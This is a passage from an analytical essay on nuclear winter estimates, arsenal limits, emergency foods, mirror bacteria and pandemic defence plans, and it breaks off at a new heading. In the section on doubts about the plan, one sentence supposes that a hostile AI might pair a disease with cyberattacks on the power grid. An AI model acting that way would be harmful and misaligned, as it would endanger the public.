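The first four wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States, its allies and Russia. In that last war, the world's crops yield about 90% fewer calories by the third or fourth year, and most of the people who starve live in countries that were not bombed. Robock and colleagues now estimate that such a war would cause about 6 billion famine deaths, under slightly different assumptions.

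### How high would the smoke rise?

These simulations begin with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so they can't show how much would reach the stratosphere. Several research groups have found similar cooling from similar amounts of soot. For example, the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a British climate model's simulation of a small war. But many studies reuse the same underlying model data, as *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

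In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and rising smoke from a war between India and Pakistan, as well as the climate. Most of the soot stayed below the weather systems, and the cooling was slight, brief and mainly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the amount of soot each group assumes and the kind of fire it expects in a crowded city. Critics add that the Los Alamos team simulated a dry plume. Moisture condensing in rising smoke gives off heat, which can push the smoke much higher.

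Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists have been divided over nuclear winter by employer since the 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. Edward Teller, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that too much was uncertain to know whether it would. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike credible. They may, but that interest is not evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

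Congress asked the US National Academies to review the question. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting report, treats the process as a chain in which each step adds to the uncertainty of the ones before. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty near the beginning of the chain, in how cities burn and what they give off, and at the end, in how people would behave. It gave no estimate of deaths and recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results. It thought a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its largest scenario was a war with 2,000 warheads. The estimate of 5.3 billion people without food assumes more than twice that many, all of them used on cities.

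The doubts lower the expected number of deaths without making it small. Someone who gives even odds to the Los Alamos result, and assumes that it holds for wars of every size, should still expect a full-scale war to starve more than 2.5 billion people on average. (Reisner's team simulated only a regional war, so the second assumption is generous.)

### Famine and extinction

About a billion people survive even in the worst row of the table. Baum reports that Robock expects survivors "especially in Australia and New Zealand", though Baum warns that survival is "no guarantee". In his review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Rodriguez thought a catastrophe that killed 90% of people and chilled the climate was also unlikely to do so.

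The case that a nuclear war could cause extinction therefore depends largely on harms that the food models omit. Robock and colleagues list the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and social order, along with fallout and ultraviolet light, and think that current models probably underestimate the damage. Researchers have started to study some of these harms. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, though far fewer than the famine would cause. The other way a nuclear war could become an existential catastrophe is if the survivors never recovered.

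Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one at about 0.1%. These figures imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's potential. The rest would be survivable, though perhaps the worst catastrophes in history.

### Baum's limit of fifty weapons

Baum proposes what he calls winter-safe deterrence, which is military force strong enough to satisfy today's nuclear-armed governments but unable to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. He assumes these governments will not give up deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening terrible retaliation) just because scientists warn them about soot, so he looks for a way to let them keep it.

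Baum proposes a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world. The number is a judgment based on the most heavily studied case, a war in which India and Pakistan each use 50 such weapons. One analysis estimated that this war would put two billion people at risk of starvation, not counting the effects of epidemics and further wars that a famine might set off. Baum thinks scientists understand the climate fairly well but know very little about how people would cope, so he can't rule out that 100 weapons might lead to a permanent collapse. Since a permanent collapse would harm all future generations, he argues that even a small chance of it is worth avoiding. He therefore sets the limit at half the number in the studied war, and would raise it if research ruled out the worst outcomes. The limit also provides some extra safety because few wars would involve every weapon in the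 world.

The choice of half is a judgement about how cautious to be, and someone else could reasonably have chosen 20 or 80. A treaty would also have to limit yields as well as numbers. In the table, raising the yield of 250 weapons from 15 to 100 kilotons more than doubles the soot, and most modern weapons are 5 to 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The countries would still know how to build more weapons, and Baum admits that a war with 50 could set off a new arms race and later a larger war.

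Fifty weapons split among five to ten countries would leave each with between five and ten. Baum doubts that this would satisfy them, since most estimates of the smallest effective arsenal for one country are between 100 and 500 weapons. He considers possible substitutes, including conventional forces, fast long-range missiles with conventional warheads, cyber weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. He thinks the most promising are neutron bombs, nuclear weapons that damage electrical equipment, and biological weapons that cause non-contagious diseases. He rules out contagious ones because they could also cause a global catastrophe.

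### The quarrel over biological weapons

Baum's suggestion drew fierce criticism online, and Koblentz, Furmanski and colleagues set out the objections at more length in *The winter-safe deterrence debate*, a roundtable hosted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Biological Weapons Convention bans all biological weapons, contagious or not, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out that every nuclear-armed country except Israel had signed it. She argued that if the United States and Russia went back to biological weapons, they would undo forty years of diplomacy and give countries such as North Korea a new reason to keep their nuclear weapons. Martin Furmanski thought biological weapons would not even deter an attack, because a government has to be sure that its retaliation will work, and these weapons are unreliable and relatively easy to defend against.

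Baum replied that he would prefer governments to stop threatening mass destruction at all, and that his proposal was a second-best solution. He had told governments not to act on it without much more study, and said it could use a mix of weapons with no biological ones. He still said he would accept harm to the treaty system if the alternative were risking a global catastrophe from nuclear war, unless that harm could itself lead to a global catastrophe. He has since changed his mind about the weapons, and writes on his *Debate Page* that they are "not so promising after all".

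His exception matters even to someone who cares only about existential risk. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%, which is 33 times his figure for nuclear war. If a revival of biological weapons programmes raised the pandemic risk to 3.4%, it would cancel the benefit of eliminating the existential risk from nuclear war. A programme that began with non-contagious diseases would train people and build laboratories that could later work on contagious ones. The treaty also protects people from biological attacks that humanity would survive, so the suggestion looks even worse to anyone who counts those deaths.

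### A hundred weapons per country

In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) propose a different limit, which leaves aside the fate of humanity. They estimate that a purely selfish country could use 100 weapons before the damage to the climate hurt its own people unacceptably.

They first check that 100 weapons would be enough to deter any adversary. Even in China, the most populous country at the time, they estimate that 100 bombs on the largest cities would kill at least 34 million people, nearly twice the death toll of the First World War. They then work out what would happen to the attacker if nobody retaliated and every other uncertainty went in its favour. A 10% fall in world harvests might end most trade in food and perhaps shut down industry. In that case, six of the nine nuclear-armed countries could not feed a substantial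 share of their people from their own land, even before counting the damage to the climate.

The paper simulates the United States in more detail because the country is rich and has plenty of farmland, drawing uncertain quantities such as the amount of soot at random many times. It assumes that soot rises with the square root of the number of weapons, because an attacker would hit the most densely built areas first. On average, using 7,000 weapons abroad would starve 5 million Americans, 1,000 would starve 140,000, and 100 would starve none. The results show that starvation rises steeply somewhere above 100 weapons, but they don't show that the limit should be 100, because the paper simulates nothing between 100 and 1,000.

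Nine countries with 100 weapons each would have 900 between them, 18 times as many as Baum would allow worldwide. Pearce and Denkenberger cite an estimate that the 144 warheads on one American submarine, at 100 kilotons each, could produce 23 million tonnes of soot. By the estimates in the table, that would leave around a billion people or more without food. A country could therefore obey the national limit and still be able to cause a global famine. The advantage of the national limit is that each country has a selfish reason to adopt it and needn't wait for the others.

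### Would smaller arsenals bring more wars?

A country with ten weapons has to worry that an enemy could destroy all ten in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it might fire first for fear of losing them, and the enemy might attack early for the same reason. Baum acknowledges the problem and adds that inspections could make it worse by revealing where the weapons are. Heavier reliance on conventional forces might also lead to smaller but more frequent wars. Pearce and Denkenberger recommend putting the 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft, which are hard to destroy in a first strike, but leave the effect on stability to future work.

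To estimate how many extra wars would cancel the benefit, suppose that with today's arsenals the chance of a full-scale war this century is Ord's 5%, and that such a war would kill 5 billion people if it caused a nuclear winter or 360 million if it didn't. Suppose also that a war fought under Baum's limit would kill 50 million people and have a 0.1% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe (both numbers are invented).

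| What one counts | Expected loss this century with today's arsenals | Expected loss per war under the limit | Wars per century that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if nuclear winter is real | 250 million | 50 million | 5 |
| Deaths, if it is not | 18 million | 50 million | 0.36 |
| Existential risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

If nuclear winter is real, the limit saves lives even if it leads to a war every 25 years, but otherwise it causes a net loss of life once the chance of war exceeds about 36%. So the dispute about smoke affects the value of the proposal more than any view about the distant future does. Baum argues from the danger of permanent collapse, but preventing a nuclear winter would also save billions of people in wars that humanity would survive, and on these figures that is reason enough to want smaller arsenals. An exclusive focus on existential risk adds a willingness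 to make sacrifices that other people would refuse, such as weakening the biological weapons ban.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Governments are moving away from both limits. The number of warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. By Robock and colleagues' count, nine countries now have roughly 12,000, and the total is growing again. Reaching Baum's limit would mean destroying all but about 50 of them. The United States and Russia own nearly 90% of the weapons, so no limit could work without them.

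New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, but Donald Trump refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on arsenals have begun. The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, with Britain and France, to start by freezing their nuclear forces at their present size.

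A hundred countries have joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has. In 2027, a United Nations panel will publish a new study of the effects of nuclear war. Robock and colleagues say that no key US agency currently funds research on the subject, and that the Defense Department's models cover blast and some fallout but not the climate. American planners could therefore approve a strike without any official estimate of how many Americans might starve as a result.

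### Preventing the war

Another approach is to make nuclear war less likely instead of less deadly. Suppose the secure crisis network described earlier cut the chance of full-scale war by 25%, the reduction the median expert gave for nuclear catastrophes. Ord's 5% estimate would then fall to 3.75%. The network would save about 62 million lives on average if nuclear winter is real, and lower existential risk by 0.025 percentage points. Governments would also have less reason to refuse it, because it would leave their arsenals unchanged.

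However, prevention can't remove all of the risk. False alarms have already come close to causing a nuclear war, and a single failure of deterrence could start one. The size of the risk is also very uncertain. According to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, two quantitative models put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Over a century that comes to 63%, more than twelve times Ord's figure. If one such war in fifty ended humanity's prospects, the existential risk would be about 1.3% instead of 0.1%.

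### Food without sunlight

A third approach is to prepare to feed people while the sky is dark. In Robock and Xia's model, there would be enough food for everyone after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot if the survivors shared food equally around the world, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now fed to animals. After 150 million tonnes, even these measures would not feed everyone, and people would need new sources of food. Pearce and Denkenberger mention mushrooms grown on wood and edible bacteria that live on natural gas, and think that scaling up such foods quickly could in theory prevent all starvation in the United States. Denkenberger works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes this research.

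The research is at an early stage. Some researchers are checking whether people could safely eat protein extracted from red maple leaves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot, but how much food people could produce would depend on how much industry, energy supply and trade survived the war. A factory that grows bacteria on gas needs gas, electricity and spare parts. Countries that had lost their cities would struggle to supply these, though many other countries would still have working industry.

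Unlike arms control, emergency foods don't require rival governments to agree on anything. Baum suggests that nuclear-armed states might pay for the preparations in exchange for keeping their weapons. One possible drawback is that a government with a year of bacterial protein in reserve might find warnings about nuclear winter less alarming. Robock and colleagues credit the original warnings with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the arms race.

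### Emergency food compared with AI safety

People who want to reduce existential risk tend to prioritize AI safety. David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues challenged that priority in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes compared to artificial general intelligence safety* (2022). For food, they multiplied the chance of a catastrophe that ruins harvests by the share of humanity's long-term prospects it would destroy, and by the share of that loss that research and planning could prevent. They made a corresponding estimate for AI safety and divided each estimate by the cost of the work. Since nobody knows the inputs, they gave each one a range, drew values at random thousands of times, and counted how often work on food was more cost-effective.

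The comparison used two sets of inputs, one drawn partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risks and the other from one of the authors. With the survey's inputs, the next dollar spent on food did more for the long-term future than a dollar spent on AI safety in about 99% of draws. For the last dollar of a $100 million food programme, the share was about 86%. With the author's inputs, the shares were 99% and 95%. The result reversed only when the three to five most important inputs were all set to their pessimistic ends.

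These percentages measure how the answer varies within the model, not how likely the model is to be right, and according to the paper, doubts about the model itself greatly lower confidence in the results. The inputs are opinions on questions nobody has data on, such as how much a famine would damage civilization a thousand years later. Denkenberger's work for the food alliance is another reason to want an independent estimate. The paper also came out before ChatGPT. Since then, the danger from AI has come to seem more pressing, which favours AI safety, but far more money has gone into AI safety, which favours food.

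Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% and from AI at 10%. If $100 million spent on food would prevent a tenth of the nuclear risk, the same money spent on AI safety would match this by removing a thousandth of the AI risk, since both reductions are 0.01 percentage points. Food is the better use of the money only if $100 million spent on AI safety would remove less than that. This depends on how difficult it is to make AI safe, which a more accurate model of famine wouldn't help to settle.

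For someone who counts present lives, emergency food can be worth funding even if AI safety is a better use of money. If the $100 million also saved a tenth of the 250 million people expected to die, each life saved would cost $4.

### Why existential risk alone draws money away

Ord's estimates put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. A donor who cares only about existential risk would therefore achieve as much by removing 1% of the AI risk as by preventing nuclear war entirely. The gap is much smaller when measured by expected deaths among people alive today. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion of them amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about three times the 250 million for nuclear war. The superforecasters rated AI the greater extinction risk but nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

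Defenders of nuclear work reply that these figures leave out most of the existential risk a war creates, because war is also an existential risk factor, something that raises existential risk indirectly by leaving humanity more exposed to other hazards. Countries at war, or afraid of one, take more chances with dangerous technology, build secret weapons and stop cooperating against pandemics. Ord himself makes this argument, and guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He puts the total at one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone. Halving the chance of a great-power war would then reduce existential risk as much as removing a twelfth of the risk from AI.

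Ord's tenth is a guess, and the argument is easy to stretch because almost any misfortune leaves humanity a little more exposed to the next one. A donor would also need to know that the money could make great-power war less likely, which is harder than paying for a crisis network. But if Ord is even roughly right, the argument favours preventing war over shrinking arsenals. Baum's limit could remove at most the 0.1 percentage points of risk that come directly from nuclear war. If smaller arsenals made great-power wars just 6% more frequent, the added risk from AI, pandemics and everything else would cancel that reduction.

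## Defences designed for the worst pandemics

A deadly pandemic is much more likely this century than a nuclear winter. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that the Center for Global Development estimates about an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Most ways of preparing for such a pandemic are broad measures. But people who worry about extinction focus on diseases designed to kill, and they would spend preparedness money differently from most health agencies.

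### Preparing by virus family

Roughly two dozen families of viruses infect people. Researchers can rank them by how likely they are to cause a pandemic, pick a typical member of each dangerous family, and develop vaccines and drugs against it in advance. When a relative of that virus appears, they already know which part of it a vaccine should target. Scientists had studied the SARS and MERS coronaviruses for years before COVID-19, so they could design a vaccine within weeks, and testing and manufacturing it took most of the following year. Governments and vaccine funders now hope to cut the whole process to 100 days.

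Preparing from a list of pathogens suits natural outbreaks, most of which come from a few families, but an attacker can read the list and choose something else. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* compares this approach to a game of whack-a-mole. The Soviet weapons programme worked for years on diseases that would resist vaccines and antibiotics. Vaccines can also come too late. The Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Some diseases may never have a vaccine, and researchers have been looking for one against HIV for forty years.

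The other approach is to stop germs before they enter the body. A good filter stops a particle whatever genes it carries, so masks and clean air work even against diseases that nobody has thought of yet. Founders Pledge leans towards donors funding germicidal ultraviolet lamps rather than a vaccine against a known natural virus, partly because fewer people fund the lamps.

The 2022 forecasts help to explain this preference. The superforecasters' medians imply that engineered diseases account for a little under half of the risk of a biological catastrophe by 2100 (0.8% out of 1.8%) but about five-sixths of the risk of biological extinction (0.01% out of 0.012%). A vaccine programme that stopped every natural pandemic would therefore remove more than half of the catastrophe risk but only about a sixth of the extinction risk. Natural pandemics matter more if humanity might not recover from one.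 If the chance of that (q) is 1%, the 1% chance of a natural catastrophe adds 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, as much as the risk of extinction from engineered diseases.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which Horn designed his tent to keep out, would have been missing from most such lists. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would have left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce one, because it works in small steps and can't flip every molecule at once, so somebody would have to build it.

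Immune systems and natural predators might miss a mirror bacterium because both recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules. Animals and many plants would be as exposed as people. Snyder-Beattie compares this to a world in which everyone has lost their immune system. He doesn't expect mirror bacteria to crowd out ordinary ones, since mirror bacteria would find less food and adapt more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but he thinks traces of them might be almost everywhere.

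Treatment would be difficult for people and impossible for forests and crops. Most antibiotics would not work because they have a handedness of their own. Snyder-Beattie estimates that if American factories made nothing but suitable antibiotics, they could supply about a tenth of the US population, and those people might have to take them every day for life.

All this is a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10% but probably not above 80%. Estimates of when anyone could make one are also imprecise. WHO says at least a decade, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says ten to 30 years.

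In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some signatories had hoped to build them, and the US National Science Foundation had put about $4 million into the idea. Some signatories describe themselves in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely call for a ban.

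### Restraints on the research

The 2024 group wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, according to slides from the National Academies, and asked for a discussion about controlling the technologies that could lead to a whole organism. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond scientific curiosity. The bacteria might be used to make mirror molecules, but chemists could probably make enough without them.

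A ban on mirror bacteria would require governments to give up unusually little. Nobody has them, and it is hard to see who would gain from having them, since a government that released them would kill its own leaders along with everyone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

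By late 2026, the restraints on mirror life were mostly statements and guidance. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference, the Spirit of Asilomar, signed an entreaty not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which reports these steps, also quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.

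Official policy is moving slowly. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research. It defines dangerous gain-of-function work as research that enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous, according to University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*. That definition doesn't fit mirror bacteria well, because their makers would be building a new organism, not enhancing an existing one. The August draft decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) doesn't name mirror life in its operative paragraphs, and governments hadn't yet agreed on all the wording of its call for precaution.

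RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) proposes that the United States begin by working with the other scientific powers, especially China. Materials and skills are available around the world, so RAND thinks secrecy is infeasible and would only make rivals suspicious. An agreement among allies alone might start the competition it was meant to prevent.

The hardest decision is where to draw the line. Some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, the mirror versions of the machines that make a cell's proteins. If the line is too close to a living organism, researchers may legally develop all the parts, leaving a reckless person (perhaps with help from AI) little work to do to make one. Patients lose useful drugs if the line is too far back. At a meeting in Geneva described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), one speaker argued for a few clear,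 narrow red lines instead of a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

These restraints reduce almost only existential risk. They do nothing against pandemics such as COVID-19 or the next flu. They help only if someone would otherwise have made mirror bacteria, and the resulting disaster might leave few survivors.

Yet the case for them doesn't depend on benefits in the far future. Snyder-Beattie guesses that mirror bacteria carried a 1–2% risk of human extinction before the warning, and that near-unanimous agreement among scientists since then has cut it by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%, which is the optimistic end of the 0.25–1% range his figures imply. If the warning removed half a percentage point, it saved an expected 40 million of the eight billion people now alive. If his guess is a thousand times too high, it still saved an expected 40,000, and the research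 given up is work that few people now want to do. Someone with a person-affecting view, who gives no weight to people who might never exist, should support the ban as strongly as Bostrom would.

### The four pillars

A ban can fail, and it doesn't cover other engineered diseases. The shelter guidebook described earlier is part of a wider plan that Snyder-Beattie published in October 2025 for surviving an attack that prevention fails to stop. The plan's four pillars are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists find a cure.

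| Pillar | Target | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | A good reusable respirator for most of the world's critical workers within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the United States | End of 2027 for the United States |
| Hardened buildings | Instructions that let ordinary people cut the germs in a building's air 1,000- to 100,000-fold within two weeks | $5–10 million a year | End of 2027 |
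| Detection | Wide recognition of any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it | Under $100 million a year | End of 2027 |
| Medical countermeasures | A treatment or vaccine once scientists know what the pathogen is | No figure | No date |

Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three could provide widespread protection for less than $1 billion.

### Masks

Snyder-Beattie recommends an elastomeric respirator, which is made of a flexible material such as silicone and seals against the face. It filters out about 99% of particles, costs around $50 today, and works for six months without new filters. A disposable N95 mask costs less than a dollar, but the wearer needs a new one nearly every day. He is fairly confident that mass production could cut the respirator's price to $10. Over a shelf life of 20 years, that would be 50 cents per person per year. A stockpile for every American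 would then cost about $170 million a year, under 2% of what he says the country spends on missile defence.

If an infected person wears one of these masks, about a hundredth of the germs they breathe out get through, provided the mask has no valve that lets breath out unfiltered. If the person next to them also wears one, about a hundredth of those germs get in. Together the two masks cut transmission by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie's team believes that no disease spread by breath could overcome such a reduction.

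The time people spend without a mask matters more than the quality of the filter. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to 15 others, roughly as with measles among people who have no immunity. If everyone uses the masks perfectly, that number falls to 0.0015 and the outbreak ends at once. But if a tenth of the exposure happens while nobody has a mask on, each case still causes 1.5 more, and the outbreak grows. Stopping it requires less than one-fifteenth of the exposure to be unmasked. For a disease that each person passes to three others, about as contagious as the first strain of COVID-19, less than a third would be enough.

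More masks would have saved lives in 2020, when the US national stockpile held too few N95s to cover essential workers. Reusable respirators would also have spared nurses the search for a fresh mask each day. Masks are therefore a clear example of a broad measure. They would be less effective against mirror bacteria, because the germs would come from the surroundings rather than from other people, so only the wearer's own mask would help. That mask would reduce exposure by a factor of 100, and Snyder-Beattie isn't sure that would be enough.

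### Buildings

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need rooms with clean air. Besides the sealed shelters described earlier, Snyder-Beattie is interested in glycol vapours, the fog that theatre smoke machines produce. Experiments in the 1940s found that they cut airborne germs about 10,000-fold. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in a real building, because fresh air keeps diluting the vapour. One such chemical is used to process natural gas, and the United States already makes enough of it to treat all of the country's industrial floor space. He considers the vapours very safe but would like more studies of people who breathe them for long periods.

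Some of this would have helped against COVID-19. Filters, vapours and ultraviolet lamps in hospitals, schools and offices would have removed virus that infected people were breathing out. Sealing a house and blowing in filtered air would have done almost nothing, because the virus came in with the people. That part of the pillar helps only if the outdoor air is deadly, so nearly all of its value is in reducing existential risk.

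### Detection

The month of warning in the table comes from a simple model. If the number of people who have caught a disease doubles every three days, it takes nine doublings to go from 0.1% of the population to about half:

0.1% × 2^9 = 51%, after 9 × 3 = 27 days.

Catching the germ at 1% would leave only about 17 days. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity adds another ten days but requires about ten times as much testing, because a rarer germ is harder to find. In the August 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie said he expected the leading American project, which reads the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 places, to reach 1% by the end of that year. He called that "not very good".

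Twenty-seven days of warning is enough time to hand out masks from a stockpile but far too little to develop a vaccine. An extra day could still be valuable, because a country can spend heavily in an emergency. The United States spent about 41% of its national income on the Second World War. If it spent half of today's national income of $30 trillion a year on fighting a disease, each extra day of warning would allow another $41 billion of work.

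This pillar would have made little difference to the discovery of COVID-19. A detection threshold of one person in a thousand is eight million people worldwide, and Chinese scientists had sequenced the virus within two weeks of the first known cluster of cases. Sewage testing might have helped later in cities such as Seattle, where doctors assumed early patients had flu and sent them home. Detection matters most for a disease that spreads silently and kills years later, such as HIV, which circulated for decades before anyone noticed it. It would also leave more time to respond to a slower disease. If cases doubled every month, detection at 0.1% of people would give nine months' notice.

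Mirror bacteria might escape tests that read ordinary DNA. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would hardly matter, because dying forests and animals would be obvious. But by then it would be too late to contain the bacteria. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.

### Medical countermeasures

Medicine is the only pillar without a budget or a deadline, even though vaccines did more than anything else to end the emergency phase of COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie's reason is that drug companies and governments already spend heavily on medicine, and that an attacker could choose a disease for which a quick vaccine is impossible. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and the mRNA method that worked well in 2020 probably wouldn't suit mirror bacteria.

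He is more hopeful about the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate machinery, so there should always be some molecule that jams it. Antibiotics work this way. He calls the idea speculative and doesn't think anyone could turn it into a rapid drug-design system within two or three years.

So priorities depend on the kind of pandemic. Someone trying to save the most lives in another COVID-19 would probably start with faster vaccines and wider access to them, then add masks and clean indoor air. To prevent extinction, they would start with masks and might do without new vaccines altogether.

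### How likely is extinction, and would the plan halve it?

Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1–3% chance, within our lifetimes, of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises this as the risk of human extinction. This is a stronger claim, because humanity might survive such a catastrophe.

The estimate is a judgement. He gives no calculation for it, but he does give reasons to think such a disease is possible. The Soviet programme is one precedent, and the US State Department says Russia and North Korea still have programmes. Very deadly diseases often die out because they kill their hosts too fast, but a disease that spread silently for years before killing, or one that lived in the soil, would not. He also worries that AI could let a small group do what once took a state. If mirror bacteria now account for 0.25 percentage points of the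 estimate, these other threats must account for the remaining 0.75 to 2.75.

Ord's estimate of 3.3% for engineered pandemics over a century is slightly higher, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012% for all biological causes is 80 to 250 times lower. There are good reasons for a low figure, though they don't establish how low it should be: no one has made a disease like this, states have little use for a weapon that would kill their own people, and some groups are so isolated that they would be hard to infect.

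The claim that the plan could cut the risk by at least half has even less support. The interviewer makes it in his introduction to the 80,000 Hours episode, attributing the belief to Snyder-Beattie's team. Snyder-Beattie says that the plan could cut the risk "substantially". The evidence is about individual parts of the plan. Engineers know how well filters work, and mask prices are easy to check, but nobody has tested the parts together, and several exist only as proposals.

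The plan looks worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Suppose $1 billion halves the risk by keeping all 340 million Americans alive through a plague that kills everyone else. If the risk is 1%, the plan saves an expected 1.7 million people now alive, at about $590 each. At the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, it saves about 20,000, at $49,000 each. American agencies routinely pay far more than $49,000 to prevent a death.

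### One country or the whole world

Over seven billion people die in that example, but someone who cares only about extinction would still count it as a success. The United States is a natural place to start because it grows its own food and produces its own energy, and studies suggest that between 12 and 45 million workers could keep its infrastructure running while everyone else stayed at home.

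People might still have enough food even if every crop died. Snyder-Beattie's team asked a researcher to suppose that this happened at the worst point in the farming year and nothing ever grew again. The researcher concluded that the country could live on stored food for about 18 months while it built factories to grow edible bacteria on natural gas. The factories would cost perhaps $500 billion and use 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity, and they could feed everyone for 500 years. Poorer countries have smaller stores and less gas.

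Respirators for the world's billion or so essential workers would cost about $10 billion at the hoped-for price, and one for every person on Earth would cost between $50 billion and $100 billion. Protecting the first country reduces extinction risk more than protecting the fiftieth, so a funder concerned only with extinction could reasonably stop early, but one who counts each death would keep going, since ten times the money could protect societies with more than twenty times as many people. Snyder-Beattie wants to protect more countries, both for humanitarian reasons and because no country is truly self-sufficient. For example, some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

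### Doubts about the plan

People might not follow the instructions. Many wore masks under their noses in 2020, beards spoil the seal on elastomeric respirators, and health workers find the respirators uncomfortable and hard to talk through. Snyder-Beattie admits that he had never worn one for a full working week, but he replies that people would take far more care if infection meant almost certain death. He points to SARS, which was about ten times as deadly as COVID-19 and which countries such as South Korea contained. This is a fair answer for the extreme case, but it also means that the masks would do less good in a milder pandemic, because fewer people would take that care.

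The defences are also vulnerable to failures of transport and power. Stockpiled supplies can't be delivered if trucks aren't running, and a power cut could let germs into clean rooms by stopping their fans. War would make defence harder. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, and Snyder-Beattie concedes that his defences are not robust to that, although stored masks would still work and would also keep out fallout. A hostile AI might combine a disease with cyberattacks on the power grid.

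Then there are the people who are ill now. A respirator in a warehouse does nothing for someone with malaria. If good malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000, the $10 billion for essential workers could save two million people, and the masks would have to beat that over their 20 years in storage. Supporters can reply that the cost per person is tiny and that hospitals could use the same respirators on tuberculosis wards. Detection has everyday uses too. The American sewage project found that one city in Missouri had as much influenza C, a type that doctors rarely test for, as influenza A. Someone concerned only with extinction doesn't need these replies, but a health minister in a poor country does. (Whether a rich government should buy such defences on ordinary cost-benefit grounds is a separate calculation.)

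### Progress in 2026

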